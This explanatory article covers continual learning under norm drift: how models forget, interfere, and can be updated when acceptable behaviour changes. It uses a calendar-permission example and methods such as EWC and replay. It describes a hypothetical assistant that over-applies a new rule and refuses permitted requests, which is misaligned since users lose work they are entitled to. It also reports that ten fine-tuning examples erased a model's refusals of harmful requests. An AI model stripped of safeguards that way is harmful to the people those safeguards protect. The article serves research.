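# Continual learning when norms change: how stability and plasticity are balanced and measured

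## What is norm drift, and what should a learning system keep?

Continual learning trains a system on a sequence of data or tasks, with each update building on the earlier ones. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setting, in which datasets arrive one at a time and the system has access only to the one it is training on. Continual learning matters for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because training one from scratch costs too much to repeat whenever facts, laws or manners change.

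Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training severely reduces their performance on what they learned earlier. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. A network first learns to recognise 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. If nothing protects the earlier learning, accuracy on the earlier digits drops almost to zero, because the network assigns every image to the latest pair.

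Stability is how well a learner keeps earlier behaviour while it learns something new, and plasticity is how well it acquires new behaviour. The two are in tension because a learner that is too stable cannot take in anything new, and one that is too plastic forgets what it learned before. Most work on this stability-plasticity dilemma assumes that the earlier lessons are still worth keeping, but some of them are not when norms change.

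A norm is a shared standard, written or unwritten, for which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. Permissions count as well as prohibitions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that the freedom to choose one's own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones, and that communities sort almost every behaviour into acceptable or not. Norms differ from values, which *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes as broader ideals that people strive for. A firm can value privacy for decades while repeatedly changing its norms about who may read what.

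Norm drift is a change over time in what counts as acceptable behaviour, so that the right response to the same situation changes. Stańczak and colleagues give the example of remote work, which many employers once saw as unprofessional and many industries now accept. A language model trained mostly on text from before the Covid pandemic could keep repeating the older judgement.

Norm drift can be slow or abrupt, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model both in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They represent the values that best suit a society at time t as a point E(t) in a high-dimensional space. In the slow version, the point takes a small random step each period, E(t+1) = E(t) + δη, where η is a random direction and δ is the length of the step. In the fast version, each period has a fixed chance of a shock that moves the point much further than δ. They give an ageing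 population as an example of slow change, and a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis as examples of sudden change.

### Virtual drift and real drift

Research on changing data makes a distinction that also applies to changing norms. P(X) describes how often a system meets each situation X, and P(y | X) describes which answer y is right in that situation.

Cossu and colleagues define virtual drift as a change in P(X) in which new situations appear but every situation already seen keeps its old answer. They define real drift as a change in P(y | X) for situations the system has met before. They note that other authors have used "virtual drift" in several ways. In their example, a robot earns a reward for touching a certain object. If a new object appears that the robot should leave alone, the drift is virtual, and touching the first object is still rewarded. If touching the first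 object is now punished, the drift is real.

Norm drift, as defined above, is real drift. This creates trouble for the usual aim of continual learning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write that aim as a sum over all tasks 1 to T:

minimise over θ: Σₜ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Dₜ [ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here θ stands for the system's adjustable parameters, f_θ(x) is its answer to input x, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The formula makes sense as long as the labels in the old datasets remain correct. But if the right answer to a request changes from "yes" in March to "no" in June, the sum contains the same request twice with opposite labels, and either answer incurs a penalty.

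Continual learning research has mostly studied virtual drift. Cossu and colleagues say that it rarely looks at real drift, which would require a network to forget selectively, and that selective forgetting is hard because a network's internal representations are entangled. Streaming machine learning, a neighbouring field, does handle real drift, but its methods aim for good performance on the present data and don't try to preserve anything else. When a norm changes, a system needs to adapt quickly on some requests and retain what it learned on the others.

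Whether a given change counts as real drift also depends on what the system receives as input. If an assistant reads the current staff handbook before each request, a new edition changes the input X, but the mapping it has to learn ("do what the handbook says") can stay the same, which would remove much of the difficulty. Wynn and colleagues hid the norm from the models they tested because stating it would have turned the task into plain instruction-following. But many norms are never written in a handbook, and communities often enforce them with silence or exclusion, without telling the newcomer what went wrong.

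Real drifts also differ in severity and in the size of their influence zone, the part of the input space they affect. A mild drift with a small influence zone leaves most earlier knowledge valid, while a severe one can invalidate much of it. Drifts can also recur, bringing back an earlier state of affairs.

### Norms added, reversed and narrowed

A norm can change in at least three ways, and they call for different things from a learner.

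An added norm covers behaviour that the system has not had to judge before. For example, a firm might give its assistant the ability to record meetings and, on the same day, require everyone's consent to a recording. Requests to record are new and the correct answers to older requests stay the same, so the drift is virtual. But a new rule can also change existing norms. Permissions are norms too, so a ban on something people used to do freely changes the correct answers to old requests, even if the handbook's existing text stays the same. The drift is virtual only if no earlier request now has a different correct answer.

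A reversed norm makes acceptable behaviour unacceptable, or the other way round. For language models, Wu and colleagues separate roughly this case, updating a model to reflect shifted values, from adding new demographic groups or new types of value. They see adding groups or types of value as similar to ordinary continual learning, because the model should keep what it learned earlier. Updating shifted values requires the model to unlearn outdated notions, so it is closer to model editing (changing specific things a model has learned) and unlearning (removing them).

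A narrowed norm keeps its old answer in some contexts and loses it in others. A company might have allowed staff to forward any internal document to outside contractors, and now allow it only for documents without customer data. This looks like the hardest of the three, since the system has to learn both the new answer and where it applies. There is some evidence that language models get such boundaries wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained only on examples that were right in their own contexts could carry the behaviour into another context where it was wrong, so faulty labels cannot explain the result.

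### The calendar example

To see how these distinctions can be counted, suppose a company runs a workplace assistant and tests it on a fixed set of 100 requests. The company then replaces a norm that allowed anyone to see a colleague's calendar with one that requires the colleague's permission.

The correct answer changes for 20 of the requests, called the reversed cases. In each, an employee asks to see the calendar of a colleague who has not given permission. The assistant used to be right to show it and should now decline. The correct answer stays the same for the other 80, called the unchanged cases. Some of these have nothing to do with calendars, such as a request to book a meeting room. Others resemble the reversed cases, such as a request from an employee to see their own calendar or that of a colleague who has given permission. The old labels are the correct answers under the earlier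 norm, and the updated labels are the correct answers under the current norm.

Looking at a colleague's calendar is still acceptable with permission, so one could say the company narrowed its norm rather than reversed it. This distinction doesn't affect the test, because the correct answer to each request has either changed or stayed the same.

Suppose that the assistant answered all 100 requests correctly under the old norm. Three learners then respond to the change as follows.

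| Learner | 20 reversed cases | 80 unchanged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen learner | Still gives the old answer to all 20 | Answers all 80 as before |
| Exact learner | Gives the new answer to all 20 | Answers all 80 as before |
| Over-applying learner | Gives the new answer to all 20 | Answers 70 as before and wrongly refuses 10 |

The frozen learner is the assistant without any update. The exact learner does what the company wanted. The over-applying learner changes in the right direction but applies the change too broadly, so it might refuse to show employees their own calendars. A tester who looked only at the 20 reversed cases could not tell the over-applying learner from the exact one.

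Experiments can easily produce over-application of this general kind. Wynn and colleagues added a small language model to a group of models discussing exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. In some runs the established models also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and kept doing so when the experimenters penalised it. In one run the true rule was to include a single symbol, but the system's description of the rule also required a triangle and two irrelevant words. The experiment suggests that it is harder to learn how far a norm extends than to learn that it exists. It does not test forgetting, because the systems inferred a rule from transcripts and the rules were deliberately arbitrary.

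The assistant should at least keep its behaviour on the 80 unchanged cases. It should arguably also keep some record of the old norm, without acting on it. Cossu and colleagues argue that a system should rely only on knowledge that remains valid but preserve the rest for possible reuse, because earlier conditions can return. For example, the company might reopen its calendars next year. A test of answers under the current norm alone would not show whether the assistant has such a record.

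"Correct" here means correct under the norm in force, whether or not that norm is good. Tomašev and colleagues make the same reservation about their own model, in which people do better when their values fit the surrounding norms. They add that resisting a social process can at times be a moral necessity.

### Where the concern comes from, and whether it is still neglected

The idea that an artificial system should keep up with changing norms predates chat assistants. It comes from machine ethics, a field that tries to give machines ethical principles or a procedure for finding them. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) argued that autonomous machines need ethics that reflect the society they operate in. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) quote his warning that "all social mores are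 subject to change" and note that only one of the ten approaches he compared could keep learning.

According to Chaput and colleagues, systems that follow hand-written principles cannot adapt when the ethical consensus changes, because their knowledge is fixed. Systems that learn from examples would probably need a new dataset and retraining from scratch. Chaput and colleagues' two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, treat a change in ethics as a change in the reward they learn from.

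In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave the name "continual value alignment" to the continual incorporation of new ethical guidelines and social norms into language models. They wrote that nobody had yet explored editing or unlearning in preference learning, the stage at which a model learns from human judgements of its answers, and they found no dedicated benchmarks for continual alignment. A year later, Stańczak and colleagues found that researchers had worked extensively on updating facts in language models, but that using the same techniques for evolving norms "remains underexplored".

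As of 2026, that description is somewhat out of date. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to early 2026, still call continual alignment the most under-studied of the three training stages they examine. But they list six representative methods and mention the first dedicated benchmarks for continual preference learning, so the gap that Wu and colleagues found has begun to close. Those benchmarks present new tasks or domains in sequence, and the old answers usually stay valid, so they test added norms better than reversed ones. Chen and colleagues also distinguish alignment forgetting, in which previously compliant behaviour gets worse, from alignment conflict, in which two norms that are both in force are incompatible. They say most current methods address only forgetting.

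Other recent authors report similar gaps. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) still calls for machines that can handle evolving values while they run, and Wynn and colleagues describe the learning of community norms as largely overlooked. These remarks deserve less weight than the surveys, because authors have a reason to call their own subject neglected.

At least some work now addresses reversed norms directly. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) starts from models that fail to keep pace with evolving norms and policies. It lists regulations, cultural norms, institutions' tolerance for risk and the guidelines given to human annotators among the things that shift after a model's release. The usual remedy is to have people relabel the data under the revised guidelines, but the paper identifies several weaknesses in this approach,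 including ambiguous guidelines and annotators whose interpretations drift. It instead proposes a framework for working out where existing training data conflict with the new policy, which is close to asking which 20 of the 100 requests have changed.

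## Why does learning a new norm disturb older behaviour?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers written as θ above. A language model has billions of weights, but no separate sets for calendars and room bookings. Most weights contribute to many answers, so training that changes one answer tends to change others.

Training usually works by gradient descent. The system answers a batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. The gradient g lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves each of the weights θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, θ_new = θ − ηg, where η is a small number called the learning rate. It then repeats this with another batch.

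If every example in a training batch concerns the new norm, the gradient does not reflect the loss on old cases. For a very small step, that loss changes by about −η(g_old · g_new), where η is the learning rate and g_old and g_new are the gradients on the old and new cases. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and both losses fall. When the dot product is negative, the step that lowers the loss on the new cases raises it on the old ones, an effect called gradient interference.

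### An assistant with two weights

A toy version of the calendar assistant, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. It gives each request the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the request concerns a calendar and x₂ is 1 if the calendar belongs to a colleague who has not given permission. The target score is +1 for showing the calendar and −1 for declining, and the loss is half the squared error. Under the old norm the weights are (1, 0), so the assistant gives every calendar request a score of +1.

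The company now trains the assistant only on reversed cases. Their input is (1, 1) and their new target is −1. The score is 1, which is 2 too high, so the gradient is (2, 2). With a learning rate of 0.25, one step lowers both weights by 0.5, to (0.5, −0.5). The score on the reversed cases drops from 1 to 0, as intended. But the score for an employee asking to see their own calendar, with input (1, 0), also drops, from 1 to 0.5. Further training moves the weights towards (0, −1). At those weights, the assistant correctly declines the reversed requests but scores 0 on employees' requests to see their own calendars, halfway between showing and declining.

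Weights of (1, −2) would have avoided this damage, because they give the right score on both kinds of request. But training used only the reversed cases, which (0, −1) fits equally well. Gradient descent reached (0, −1) because it was closer to the starting weights.

### Estimating the damage

Before the update, the toy assistant was already perfect on employees' own calendars, so the old loss had a slope of zero there and the product g_old · g_new predicted no damage. The damage came from curvature, which is how sharply the old loss bends upwards as the weights leave its lowest point. A standard approximation captures this:

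damage ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

Here d is the update, written as a column listing the change in each weight, and dᵀ is the same list written as a row. F is the Fisher information matrix of the old behaviour, which has one row and one column per weight. To compute F, one samples the old model's answers in situations from the old behaviour, takes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, and averages the results. A large diagonal entry means the old answers are sensitive to that weight, and the other entries describe how changes to pairs of weights combine.

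Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for language models in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They define damage as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to the old correct answers.

In an invented example, a model has two weights and F = diag(10, 0.1), a matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.2 along the first weight raises the loss on old answers by ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. The same step along the second raises it by ½ × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.002, a hundred times less. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the first step lowers the typical probability of an old answer by about 18% and the second by about 0.2%. Doubling either step would quadruple the rise in loss.

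In the single-author preprint *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) proves that a formula of this form is exact for models that train only a linear layer on fixed features, using squared-error loss. The toy calendar assistant is such a model. For employees' own calendars, the matrix that replaces F is diag(1, 0). The harmful update (−1, −1) raises the loss on those calendars by ½, while the update (0, −2), which leads to the better solution, leaves it unchanged.

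Some evidence suggests that the approximation also works for a large model. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues compared predicted and actual degradation of aligned behaviour across 30 tasks in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They report an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they measured a version that keeps only the diagonal of F against the full matrix, they scored its quality at 0.887. Springer and colleagues call the full matrix intractable for models with billions of weights, so the "full" version presumably involved some estimation too.

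### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the old behaviour starts at its optimum. If it doesn't, the formula also needs a slope term, g_old · d. This term can be negative, in which case learning the new cases improves performance on the old ones. An assistant trained towards many aims at once is unlikely to be at its optimum for each of them.

F also describes sensitivity only at the starting point, and sensitivity changes as the weights move. Störk's correction averages the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. In Störk's tests on networks trained throughout, predictions from the starting curvature alone correlated with actual forgetting at 0.93 to 0.95 in a shallow network, but at only about 0.4 in some deeper ones.

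Springer and colleagues argue that attempts to steer around sensitive weights can fail because the loss on the new task is curved. An update may begin almost at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend into them. Under their conditions, the distance moved into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling the early training time multiplies this minimum damage by 16. Their experiments support parts of this account but do not test the t⁴ law. When they fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, the overlap between the update and F mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, but it did not when they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small add-on matrices. A norm change probably belongs to a simpler case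 that they treat separately, where the new examples push directly on sensitive behaviour and damage starts with the first training step.

When a norm changes, someone has to choose which old behaviour to include in F. If F covers all 100 of the company's test requests, the formula counts the intended change on the 20 reversed cases as damage. F should cover only the 80 unchanged cases to estimate the harm the company cares about. The small-step assumption also looks doubtful on the reversed cases, where the probability of the old answer has to fall from near 1 to near 0.

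### Why updates hit sensitive weights

Learning a new task can disturb older behaviour because the weight updates fall disproportionately along the few directions to which that behaviour is highly sensitive. A large network's weights can move in a vast number of directions, so a random update would almost always miss those few. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the update for a new task lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss curved most sharply. They estimate that this alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than random changes of the same size would have.

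The effect persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data cannot be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues trace it to the old training, which leaves the network's weight matrices dominated by a few strong directions. Signals pass forward through these matrices when the network computes an answer, and error signals pass back through them when it learns, so the new gradients and the old task's sensitive directions end up in the same small region of the weight space. They prove this only for simplified, linear networks, but the alignment also appeared in ordinary ones. In the same tests, an estimate of the ½dᵀFd type, using a closely related matrix, followed the early rise in old-task loss. An estimate from slopes alone captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted that the loss would fall.

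Similarity between tasks still matters. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that the size of LoRA's add-on matrices affects forgetting only when the tasks' subspaces are similar. Requests for one's own calendar and for a colleague's are probably very similar, which suggests that the unchanged cases closest to a reversed norm are the most likely to be forgotten.

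### When the same request needs a new answer

Interference between unrelated tasks depends at least partly on which weights the learner settles on, since weights that serve both tasks may well exist, as they did in the toy example. When a new norm reverses the right answer to a case, no weights can serve both norms on that case, because an identical input cannot get both the old answer and the new one.

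Störk gives a formula for the lowest excess loss that one predictor can reach when two tasks share inputs and disagree about the answers. With squared error and two equally common tasks, it is

½ E[ p(1 − p) × gap² ]

where p is the probability, judging from the input alone, that the old task applies, gap is the difference between the two correct answers, and E is the average over inputs. In the calendar example the correct scores are +1 and −1, so the gap is 2. If nothing in the request shows which norm applies, p is ½ and the minimum is ½ × ¼ × 4 = ½. The assistant can do no better than to score 0 and be equally wrong under both norms. If the request carries a date or the relevant edition of the handbook, p is 0 or 1 and the minimum falls to zero.

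This limit applies to a system that must serve both norms, such as one assistant shared by two offices with different rules. A company that has replaced its norm wants the assistant to lose the old answers on the 20 reversed cases, so protecting them would be a mistake. In one of Störk's simulations, two tasks conflicted on features they shared. Ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. A method that blocked changes to the old task's features kept the old task intact but left a loss of 13.94 on the new one. Störk counts this as a gain, since the learner can fit the new task later. But that delay is a failure for an assistant that should already have stopped showing calendars.

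Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, give an example in which a cue resolves the conflict. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its input over time, on 18 simple cognitive tasks in sequence. These included Go tasks, where the correct response is towards a stimulus, and Anti tasks, where it is in the opposite direction. Eighteen of the network's input units indicated which task was in force. With replay, which mixes stored earlier examples into new training, accuracy stayed at or above 95% on almost every task after every stage. Among the few exceptions were Go tasks tested just after training on Anti tasks began, and accuracy on these later recovered. The cue therefore made it possible to keep both answers, but did not entirely prevent interference while the network was learning the second.

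The closest evidence on reversals without such a cue concerns facts rather than norms. In the preprint *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-2-small, an early language model, 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing. Accuracy on the original 2,000 dropped only to about 93%. They then trained the model on 1,000 statements contradicting the 1,000 newer facts, which badly damaged its recall of the original 2,000, even though these were unrelated to the contradictions. Accuracy on the original facts fell below 60% with as few as 10 to 100 contradictions, and restricting the changes to little-used parts of the network did not prevent the damage.

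The damage also appeared with LoRA when both kinds of update had the same training settings. This suggests that longer training is not the only cause, although contradictory facts took about twice as many passes through the data to learn. The pattern held in two larger models, GPT-2-xl and GPT-J-6B. All three models tested are small and old by current standards, and the facts were single sentences, such as one stating a person's mother tongue. Clemente and colleagues leave open whether changes to a system's values would do the same damage. If they did, reversing a norm could harm how the system handles even requests unrelated to calendars.

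### Forgetting that is partly an illusion

Most other experiments add new material without making any old answer wrong, so they are better evidence about the 80 unchanged cases than about the 20 reversed ones.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a large drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean a model has lost the knowledge. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards to answer questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

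Zheng and colleagues checked whether the model had lost the facts by briefly retraining saved copies of it on half of the original questions and testing them on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. The copy saved after the first 150 steps of training still scored near 100%, and the one saved at the end scored 96%. The model had kept the facts and lost what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. Early in training, the gradients for the two groups pointed in opposite directions even though no fact about one group contradicted a fact about the other. When the training data included some of the old questions, the model still lost the alignment at first but then regained it, much like the temporary drop that researchers call the stability gap.

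Safety training showed the same pattern. Training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that shifted its identity reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0% on a standard test. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. No norm had changed here either, since refusing harmful requests was right throughout.

If updating a norm damages behaviour in the unchanged cases, a small amount of retraining might repair it. But the old norm might also remain in the model after the update, and later training on something else could bring it back. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Clemente and colleagues report accuracy on the old facts, which alone cannot distinguish lost knowledge from lost alignment, so some of the damage they found may also be recoverable.

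### Losing the ability to learn

After long training, a network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. This is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it by training networks on a long series of equally hard tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

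A second experiment separated this effect from forgetting. The network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time, and kept training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, which suggests its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive, and the rest had become less varied.

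In the experiment closest to a changed norm, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million time steps, so the best way of walking changed too. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got progressively worse. But its performance also collapsed when the friction never changed, which suggests that prolonged training was enough to cause the problem. The robot did not have to preserve any other behaviour, so the experiment tests adaptation but not retention.

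Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline, for example by resetting a few little-used units during training. They did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. A company that revises its norms a few times a year also faces far fewer than 2,000 tasks, so loss of plasticity is a more plausible worry for a system that updates constantly over a long period.

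### What happens when old representations are held still

Holding a network's internal state in place might prevent weight changes from disturbing old behaviour. Si and Qin tested the drawbacks of doing this. They trained an image-recognition network on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five kinds of image, and used replay to preserve performance on earlier tasks. The network continued to perform well on the first task while the patterns of activity produced by that task's images gradually changed. This change in internal representations is called representational drift. Unlike norm drift, it doesn't change which answers are right.

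They then recorded the representations after the first task and added a penalty for moving away from them:

loss = replay loss + λₐ × (average distance from the recorded representations)

Raising λₐ reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Similarly, strong elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, almost froze the representations, and the network learned later tasks poorly.

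Si and Qin acknowledge that the penalty may hamper learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that a better-designed anchor might hamper it less. They also told the network at test time which task it was facing, and none of the image tasks reversed an earlier answer. An anchor could hamper learning more after a norm change if it covered the reversed cases, because it would hold in place the representations behind the answers the network has to change.

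## How do training methods protect old behaviour while allowing change?

Most continual learning methods take one of five approaches. They penalise changes to important weights, replay earlier examples, train the system to match the outputs of its earlier version, remove the harmful part of each update, or give new material its own weights. Each has a setting that shifts the balance between stability and plasticity, and each relies on some record of the old behaviour. Unless someone removes the cases where the norm has reversed from that record, the method will protect the outdated norm as well as the behaviour that is still correct.

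### Penalties on important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty mentioned in the previous section. They store two things after a network has learned task A: its weights θ*, and the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F. The network then learns task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

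L_B is the loss on the new task, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and it pulls harder on the important ones. λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero the network trains as usual, and at a very high value the important weights hardly move. EWC adds little overhead, because it stores two extra numbers per weight and needs no old examples once it has computed F.

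Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn a new task. With EWC, it learned new tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Agents with ordinary training never reached a combined score of 1 across the games, whereas agents with EWC learned to play several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

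No old answer became wrong in any of these tests. The two-weight calendar assistant from the previous section shows what happens when one does. Its weights start at (1, 0), and it now trains only on reversed cases, with a target score of −1. Suppose F covers only employees' requests to see their own calendars, which gives importances of (1, 0). The penalty then holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free. For any positive λ, training reaches (1, −2), and the assistant answers both kinds of request correctly.

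Now suppose F covers the assistant's whole earlier behaviour, with equal numbers of own-calendar and colleague-calendar requests. The importances become (1, ½), and raising λ protects both the unchanged cases and the outdated answer. The score on a reversed case settles at 1 − 6/(3 + λ). With λ = 1 this is −0.5, so the assistant leans towards declining. With λ = 3 it is 0, and above that the assistant keeps showing the calendar. Between λ = 1 and λ = 3, the score on employees' own calendars improves from 0.5 to 0.67.

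### Replay

Replay draws its earlier examples from a memory buffer. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Continual Learning*, write the usual loss as

L = λ L_new + (1 − λ) L_replay

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours plasticity. A larger buffer represents the old behaviour more fully. Replay requires storage and adds computation to every training step. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would have to grow with the number of tasks. Many later methods fix the size of the buffer and overwrite old entries. A common rule, reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025), most replay methods choose what to replay uniformly at random or by simple rules of thumb.

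Such rules don't depend on whether a stored answer is still right. If the buffer contains requests to see a colleague's calendar, it also contains the answer "show", even if that answer is no longer right.

### What happens when stored answers are out of date

Suppose that the training data contain the same calendar request many times. A share w of the training weight carries the old label, "show", and the remaining 1 − w carries the updated label, "decline". If the model gives probability p to showing the calendar, its average log loss on this request is

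ℓ(p) = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −w/p + (1 − w)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = w. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so p = w is the minimum. The loss is therefore lowest when the model follows the old norm with probability w, and training longer on the same mixture cannot lower it further.

In an invented example, each training batch has 50 new examples, all reversed cases with the updated label, and 50 examples from the buffer, of which 10 are reversed cases with the old label. The share of reversed cases with the old label, w, is then 10/60. An assistant that samples its answers will show the calendar one time in six, while one that always gives its most likely answer will decline every time and score perfectly in a test. If the company's next update is about something else, such as recording meetings, all calendar examples will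 then come from the buffer. If the buffer holds ten with the old label and five with the updated one, w rises to two thirds and showing the calendar becomes the more likely answer again.

One way to remove the conflict is to relabel the stored requests with their updated answers, which brings w to zero and keeps them as training examples for the new norm. Someone first has to work out which examples the change affects. Deleting the stale examples also brings w to zero and needs no new labels. But careless deletion might also remove similar requests whose answers haven't changed, such as requests to see one's own calendar. These examples help stop the assistant from over-applying the new norm.

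A context cue, such as the edition of the handbook, keeps both labels and removes the conflict, as it did in Störk's formula, where w becomes 1 under the old edition and 0 under the new. The company can also easily return to the old norm. However, the assistant needs the right cue with every request.

Clemente and colleagues favour a similar approach for facts. They point out that people who heard that Pluto was no longer a planet remembered both the old and new classifications, and why the change was made. They also offer a possible way to find conflicts before training. Simple classifiers could use a language model's internal activity and gradients to sort statements into new, familiar and contradictory ones with high accuracy. They did not test this on norms.

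Many tests of continual learning accidentally give the model a cue about which task applies. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) notes that work on forgetting in reinforcement learning typically considers only tasks that are entirely different. The input itself then shows which task applies, but this cue is missing when a norm is reversed.

### Refreshing the memory

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, designed a replay buffer for labels that flip. They simulated a recommendation system by labelling some kinds of image as liked and others as disliked, then reversing some labels partway through. Their buffer groups similar examples into clusters and tracks the recent labels around each one. When enough recent examples have the opposite label, the cluster switches to it, and a cluster with mixed labels can split in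 two. Mixed clusters also supply fewer examples for replay, because the chance of drawing from a cluster is tanh(4(c₁ − c₂)/(c₁ + c₂)), where c₁ and c₂ count its two most common labels. That chance is about 98% when the labels divide 80 to 20, but only 38% when they divide 55 to 45.

For the calendar assistant, the effect of a switch would depend on how finely the clusters divide the requests. If requests for a user's own calendar and for a colleague's fell into the same cluster, a switch would relabel both.

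*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), a method that deletes stale examples instead. AMR deals with known image classes that return in a changed form. For each returning class, it measures how uncertain a pretrained network is about the stored images and about the incoming ones. It then compares the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If the gap is too large, AMR deletes all the stored images of that class and replaces them with new ones.

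Reservoir sampling would take much longer to remove the old examples. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that when the buffer holds K classes, n new images of a class displace only about n/K of its old ones. In a buffer of 5,000 images and ten classes, 100 new images would replace about 10 of the 500 stored for that class. Partial replacement would not be enough for a reversed norm. If current and stored examples count equally and AMR has refreshed a fraction α of the stored ones, the derivation above gives w = (1 − α)/2, so refreshing half of them would still leave a 25% chance of the old answer.

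Ashrafee and colleagues adapted four standard image collections so that new classes arrived in five or ten stages. At one to four of those stages, earlier classes returned with their pixels rearranged. They tested AMR with five replay methods and compared it with no adaptation and with full relearning, which retrains the model on a full labelled set of the changed images. The table gives final accuracy for plain replay with a buffer of 5,000 images.

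| Image collection | Changes | Accuracy without any change | No adaptation | Full relearning | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 80.6% | 58.8% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 4 | 22.9% | 11.0% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 9.9% | 7.1% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

AMR did less well with some of the other replay methods. With Strong Experience Replay, for example, it reached 20.9% on CIFAR100 after four changes, compared with 25.3% for full relearning and 11.0% for no adaptation. On Tiny-ImageNet with a buffer of 500, AMR sometimes did worse than no adaptation.

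AMR saved fewer labels with a larger buffer. With 500 images in the buffer, it needed 125 labelled images per class on CIFAR10 and 10 on CIFAR100, while full relearning needed 5,000 and 500. With the larger buffer used in the table, AMR needed 1,250 and 100, so the saving fell from a factor of 40 to 4 on CIFAR10 and from 50 to 5 on CIFAR100. Ashrafee and colleagues also report savings in training time and computation on all four collections, but only in charts.

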